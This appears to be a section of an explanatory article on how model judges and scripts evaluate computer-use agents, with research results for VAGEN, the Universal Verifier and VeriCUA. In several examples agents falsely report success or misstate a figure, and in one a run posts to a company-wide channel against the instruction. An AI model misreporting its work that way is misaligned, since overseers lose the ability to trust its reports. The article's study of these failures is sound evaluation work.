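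Chow and colleagues kept the revised instructions from WebArena Verified but went back to checking results, scoring most tasks on the agent's answer or the state of the website. On 581 tasks, averaged over the sites and three models, Baya succeeded 77.8% of the time. A conventional agent with both a browser and the programming interface reached 66.7%, and one with only a browser reached 55.1%. The conventional agents had an extra way to succeed, because they could also pass through WebArena Verified's own check. If the network check had been the only one for tasks that change something, many tasks that Baya completed would have been marked as failures.

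Tasks that ask for a particular page were harder to convert. Baya doesn't need to open a page to get information from it, so Chow and colleagues required the agent to return text found only on the intended page. This works if the user wants the information. But a user who says "Open my todos page" wants to see the page, and an agent could pass the converted task without displaying anything.

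## Model judges that read the recording or inspect the machine

A judge model reads the instruction, examines evidence and decides whether the run succeeded, without needing a list of acceptable results for each task. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to find a photo of Mount Hua and name the file after the mountain. The benchmark's script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of accepted names didn't include that version. A judge model could easily accept the name, but it might also accept a photo of the wrong mountain.

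### What different judges can see

Judges differ mainly in the evidence they receive:

| Evidence | Errors the judge can avoid | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | Rejecting a valid result because a fixed rule didn't anticipate it | Earlier events, and anything the last screen doesn't show |
| Whole recording | Also missing evidence that has left the screen | Stored data that no screenshot shows |
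| Recording and live machine | Also mistaking what the screen shows for what the application has saved | Events that left no record |

All three kinds of model judge replace the fixed rule that produces the verdict. They can also interpret a loosely worded instruction, although they can't determine which of two reasonable meanings the user intended. Reading the whole recording makes the verdict depend less on when the check happens. Inspecting the machine helps when the display and the saved data disagree.

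*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives three examples of such disagreements. An agent types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the file is saved, edits an image but never exports it, or adds a bookmark that Chrome fails to keep. All three runs look correct in the screenshots.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use agents and an evaluator for their runs, shows how several pieces of evidence fit together. In its illustration, the agent has to export a spreadsheet as a PDF:

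| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded export command | The agent tried to export the document | Whether the export worked |
| A check for the file | A PDF exists | Whether it has the right contents |
| The PDF opened in an application | What the PDF contains and how it looks | Whether the contents match the spreadsheet |

The evaluator answers the last question by comparing the PDF with the spreadsheet.

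### How VAGEN gathers evidence

VAGEN, the judge that Cui and colleagues built, starts with the cheapest evidence. A language model first summarises each of the agent's steps in one sentence. It keeps what the agent saw and did but leaves out its plans, which may contain mistakes. VAGEN then works through up to three stages:

1. It tries to decide from the instruction, the last screenshot and the summary.
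2. If these aren't enough, it asks for screenshots of particular earlier steps.
3. If the answer is still unclear, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the machine with the mouse and keyboard.

It stops as soon as it has enough evidence, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.

One task is to switch on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opened the right menu and clicked, but the menu closed before any screenshot could show whether the switch had moved. The agent reported success. VAGEN checked two earlier screenshots without finding an answer, then took a new one, which showed a notification still on the desktop. It opened the menu, found the switch off, confirmed this with shell commands and marked the run as failed.

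Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with simpler judges on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on OSWorld-Verified. All the judges also used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Judge | Main evidence | Accuracy against human labels | Accuracy against the benchmark's scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| WebRL | Last screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 73.9% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 77.2% |
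| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 78.1% |
| ProRe | Live checks of claims drawn from the recording | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| VAGEN | Selected screenshots and the live machine | 92.9% | 83.1% |

About 65% of the runs had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed with the human labels about 65% of the time. The last-screenshot judge did only a little better.

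The judges also differ in their instructions and procedures, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. A more direct test removed VAGEN's access to the live machine, and its accuracy against the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, a difference of about 17 runs. Removing only the mouse and keyboard reduced it to 79.4%, and removing only the commands reduced it to 82.0%. On this benchmark, opening an application and looking seems to have helped more than running commands.

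### What the gap between scripts and people means

VAGEN's accuracy is 9.8 points lower against the scripts than against the human labels, mostly because the scripts were wrong. Reviewers overturned 34 of the scripts' failing verdicts, so a judge that agreed with the reviewers on all 361 runs would score only 90.6% against the scripts. Going by the published percentages, VAGEN passed about 50 runs that the scripts failed but only about 14 that the reviewers failed, so it must have passed nearly all of the 34 runs that the scripts wrongly rejected.

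Using scripts as ground truth also shrinks the measured gap between good and bad judges. VAGEN beats the last-screenshot judge by 19.1 points when both are scored against human labels, but by only 12.9 when they are scored against the scripts. A developer who tuned a judge to agree with the scripts would eventually train it to repeat the scripts' mistakes.

By the same human labels, the scripts were still right on 90.6% of runs, only 2.3 points below VAGEN. All 34 of their known errors were false negatives, while VAGEN made roughly 14 false positives and 11 false negatives. Because VAGEN's errors nearly cancel, it would give the agent a score of about 66%, close to the true 65.4%, while the scripts gave it 55.9%. VAGEN's errors also nearly cancelled for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent. But results for two agents on one benchmark are not enough to rely on errors cancelling, and individual verdicts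 can still be wrong when the average is accurate.

### The Universal Verifier

Some judges have only the recording, so how they search it matters. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks that first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone. An early version wrote and applied the criteria in one step, and tended to choose ones that the agent had already met. Another common mistake was to invent requirements. For a task to find a concert and songs by the artists, the model also required ticket information and links.

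The Universal Verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the criteria twice, once from the agent's actions and text alone and once with the screenshots, to spot unsupported claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%. A separate step checks for unwanted side effects, such as adding a product to the cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times.

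The judge gives separate scores for the agent's conduct and the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it without a login gets full marks for conduct and fails on the result. This helps separate failures caused by broken tasks from those caused by the agent's own mistakes, which look the same under a single pass-or-fail verdict.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts on results with human labels for 140 runs:

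| Judge | Underlying model | Cohen's κ with human labels | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter, but not much better overall. The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, which is useful when developers use its verdicts to choose training examples. But it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. With these error rates, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks would score about 61%.

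On a second set of 106 runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with the human labels with a κ of 0.58. The reviewers agreed with each other with a κ of 0.53 to 0.57, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

That conclusion depends on the choice of human labels. The reviewers judged each run before seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, and again afterwards. The verifier's κ with individual reviewers was 0.39 before and 0.63 after, so the reviewers at first agreed with each other more than with the verifier. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on results, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure.

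Some of these changes corrected oversights. In a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, the agent set the filters correctly but missed a cheaper car in the results. One reviewer initially trusted the run because the method looked sound. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and comparing the same reviewers before and after can't separate the two effects.

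Rosset and colleagues also had an expert re-examine 30 runs that human reviewers had marked as successful in AgentRewardBench, the collection labelled by Lù and colleagues. The expert judged that eight had failed (27%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 44%). In one, the user wanted the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. These verdicts come from one person applying Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines. If the expert was right, some of the runs that human reviewers accepted and rule-based checkers rejected had really failed, so those checkers were better than they seemed.

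### When the judge can say that it doesn't know

The judges described so far must choose between success and failure even when evidence is missing. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that can also abstain. The judge first inspects the machine or the recording, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and marks each one as met, unmet or unknown.

In VeriCUA, a file, a database record or a screenshot taken after an action can serve as evidence of what happened. The agent's claim that it has finished can help decide where to look, but can't show that a requirement is met. On a live machine, VeriCUA needs at least one reading of stored data to mark a requirement as met, and two separate checks to mark it as unmet. A run passes if every essential requirement is met and fails if any is unmet; otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

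In one phone task, the agent had to record a single video, but it recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler judges passed the run, but VeriCUA failed it after finding all three clips in the phone's media storage.

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on live machines in three benchmarks, with the benchmarks' own checkers as the reference:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of a last-screenshot judge | Accuracy of VeriCUA, with abstentions counted as failures | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
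|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The last column unfairly favors VeriCUA over the other judge, because VeriCUA could leave out the hardest runs. Someone still has to review those runs or decide how to count them. On ScienceBoard, the agent succeeded on 23.7% of tasks, so marking every run as a failure would have been correct 76.3% of the time, more often than the last-screenshot judge was.

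Errors in OSWorld's official checker also affect these figures. VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the checker had failed, but Sun and colleagues say the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them. If so, VeriCUA's false-positive rate falls from 13.9% to about 5.5%.

Access to stored data mainly lets VeriCUA reach a verdict on more runs. On AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs by looking at the interface alone and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly passed three of the 41 failed runs either way.

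When a recording contains no evidence about a requirement, VeriCUA leaves it unknown. But for the published results on recordings, Sun and colleagues settled unresolved runs, including 23% of the WebArena runs, with a quick initial judgment by the same model. Those accuracy figures therefore include verdicts for which VeriCUA had not found enough evidence.

### The cost of looking further

Rosset and colleagues report 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots. Sun and colleagues say VeriCUA costs about ten times as much as a judge that makes a single call. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recordings with human labels, VeriCUA processed 345,000 to 378,000 tokens (small units of text or image data) per run. Three simpler judges together used 33,000 to 35,000 tokens.

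VeriCUA was right on 87.2% of all the recordings, barely more than the 87.0% that OSReward's own single-call judge reached with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The difference was much larger on the 284 hardest recordings, at 70.4% against 57.0%, but a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7% on those. It would make sense to start with a cheap judge and investigate further only when the case is difficult, as VAGEN does within a single run.

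Inspecting a live machine can take less computation than searching a recording. In one AndroidWorld test, VeriCUA used only about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, probably because a database query returns much less data than a series of screenshots. A model-written script for the task used about 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds.

### Plausible but wrong results

In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) object that model judges accept wrong answers, citing a travel-time question from WebArena. According to Zhu and colleagues, the agent gave two times, 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53. WebArena's judge model passed the run, although the reference answer was 63 minutes. Cristescu and colleagues therefore use programs that check the application's final state.

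Their solution wouldn't help with this question, because the answer leaves nothing in an application to check. A program could still compare 53 with 63, and benchmarks should use a program for comparisons this simple. OSWorld 2.0 roughly follows this policy by reserving judge models for questions that are hard to write as rules.

A model judge can also replace one bias with the opposite one. For the 310 WebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, the percentages that Lù and colleagues published imply the following:

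| | Successful runs passed, out of 119 | Failed runs passed, out of 191 | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 119 | 0 | 38.4% |
| WebArena's own checkers | 64 | 17 | 26.1% |
| A GPT-4o judge | 107 | 46 | 49.4% |

The judge made fewer mistakes than the checkers, 58 against 72, but its score was about as far from the human one.

Newer judges still make such mistakes. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions produced recordings of competent work that didn't match the request. In one, the user asks for a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing, colouring and exporting a pentagon.

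The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, accepted 71.8% of the matching recordings and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones. These were difficult cases, selected because three other models often got them wrong. On the easier cases, its acceptance and rejection rates averaged 92.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a run that posted an update to a company-wide chat channel, contrary to the instruction.

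Search tools raised GPT-5.5's average on the difficult cases from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered that of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model, from 77.6% to 70.4%. The judge must also recognise which detail matters, and a recording shows few obvious signs of failure when the agent does the wrong task well.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. Reporting false positives and false negatives separately would also help.

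### Inspection that changes the evidence

A judge that operates the machine can change what it is supposed to check. Opening an unread email marks it as read, and reloading a page can discard a draft.

In one experiment, Cui and colleagues told VAGEN not to change anything and used a second language model to help enforce this. VAGEN was only slightly less accurate without the restriction, so it seldom damaged important evidence. But instructions to a model are a weak safeguard, and Cui and colleagues recommend running such judges on isolated machines with limited permissions.

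VeriCUA has firmer protection because, on live machines, it can use only commands from a fixed list, and the software around it rejects inputs that might run others. It also checks whether the stored data it plans to read differs before and after the inspection. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues save a snapshot when the agent stops, so each inspection can start from the same state after a restore of about 15 seconds. NorthCUA's evaluator keeps evidence from before the inspection separate from a log of its own actions, so a reviewer can tell which changes the agent made.

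These precautions work best on a test machine that the researchers control. On a real online account, even viewing a message may notify the sender.

### Events that nobody recorded

A judge working after the run can't detect an event that left no trace, such as a brief pause at a breakpoint between two screenshots. VeriCUA's rules would leave that requirement unknown, which is better than guessing but doesn't establish whether the agent met it.

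More frequent screenshots could catch some of these events, and an application's own log might contain others. If the designers had attached a hook before the run, a judge could also read what the hook recorded.
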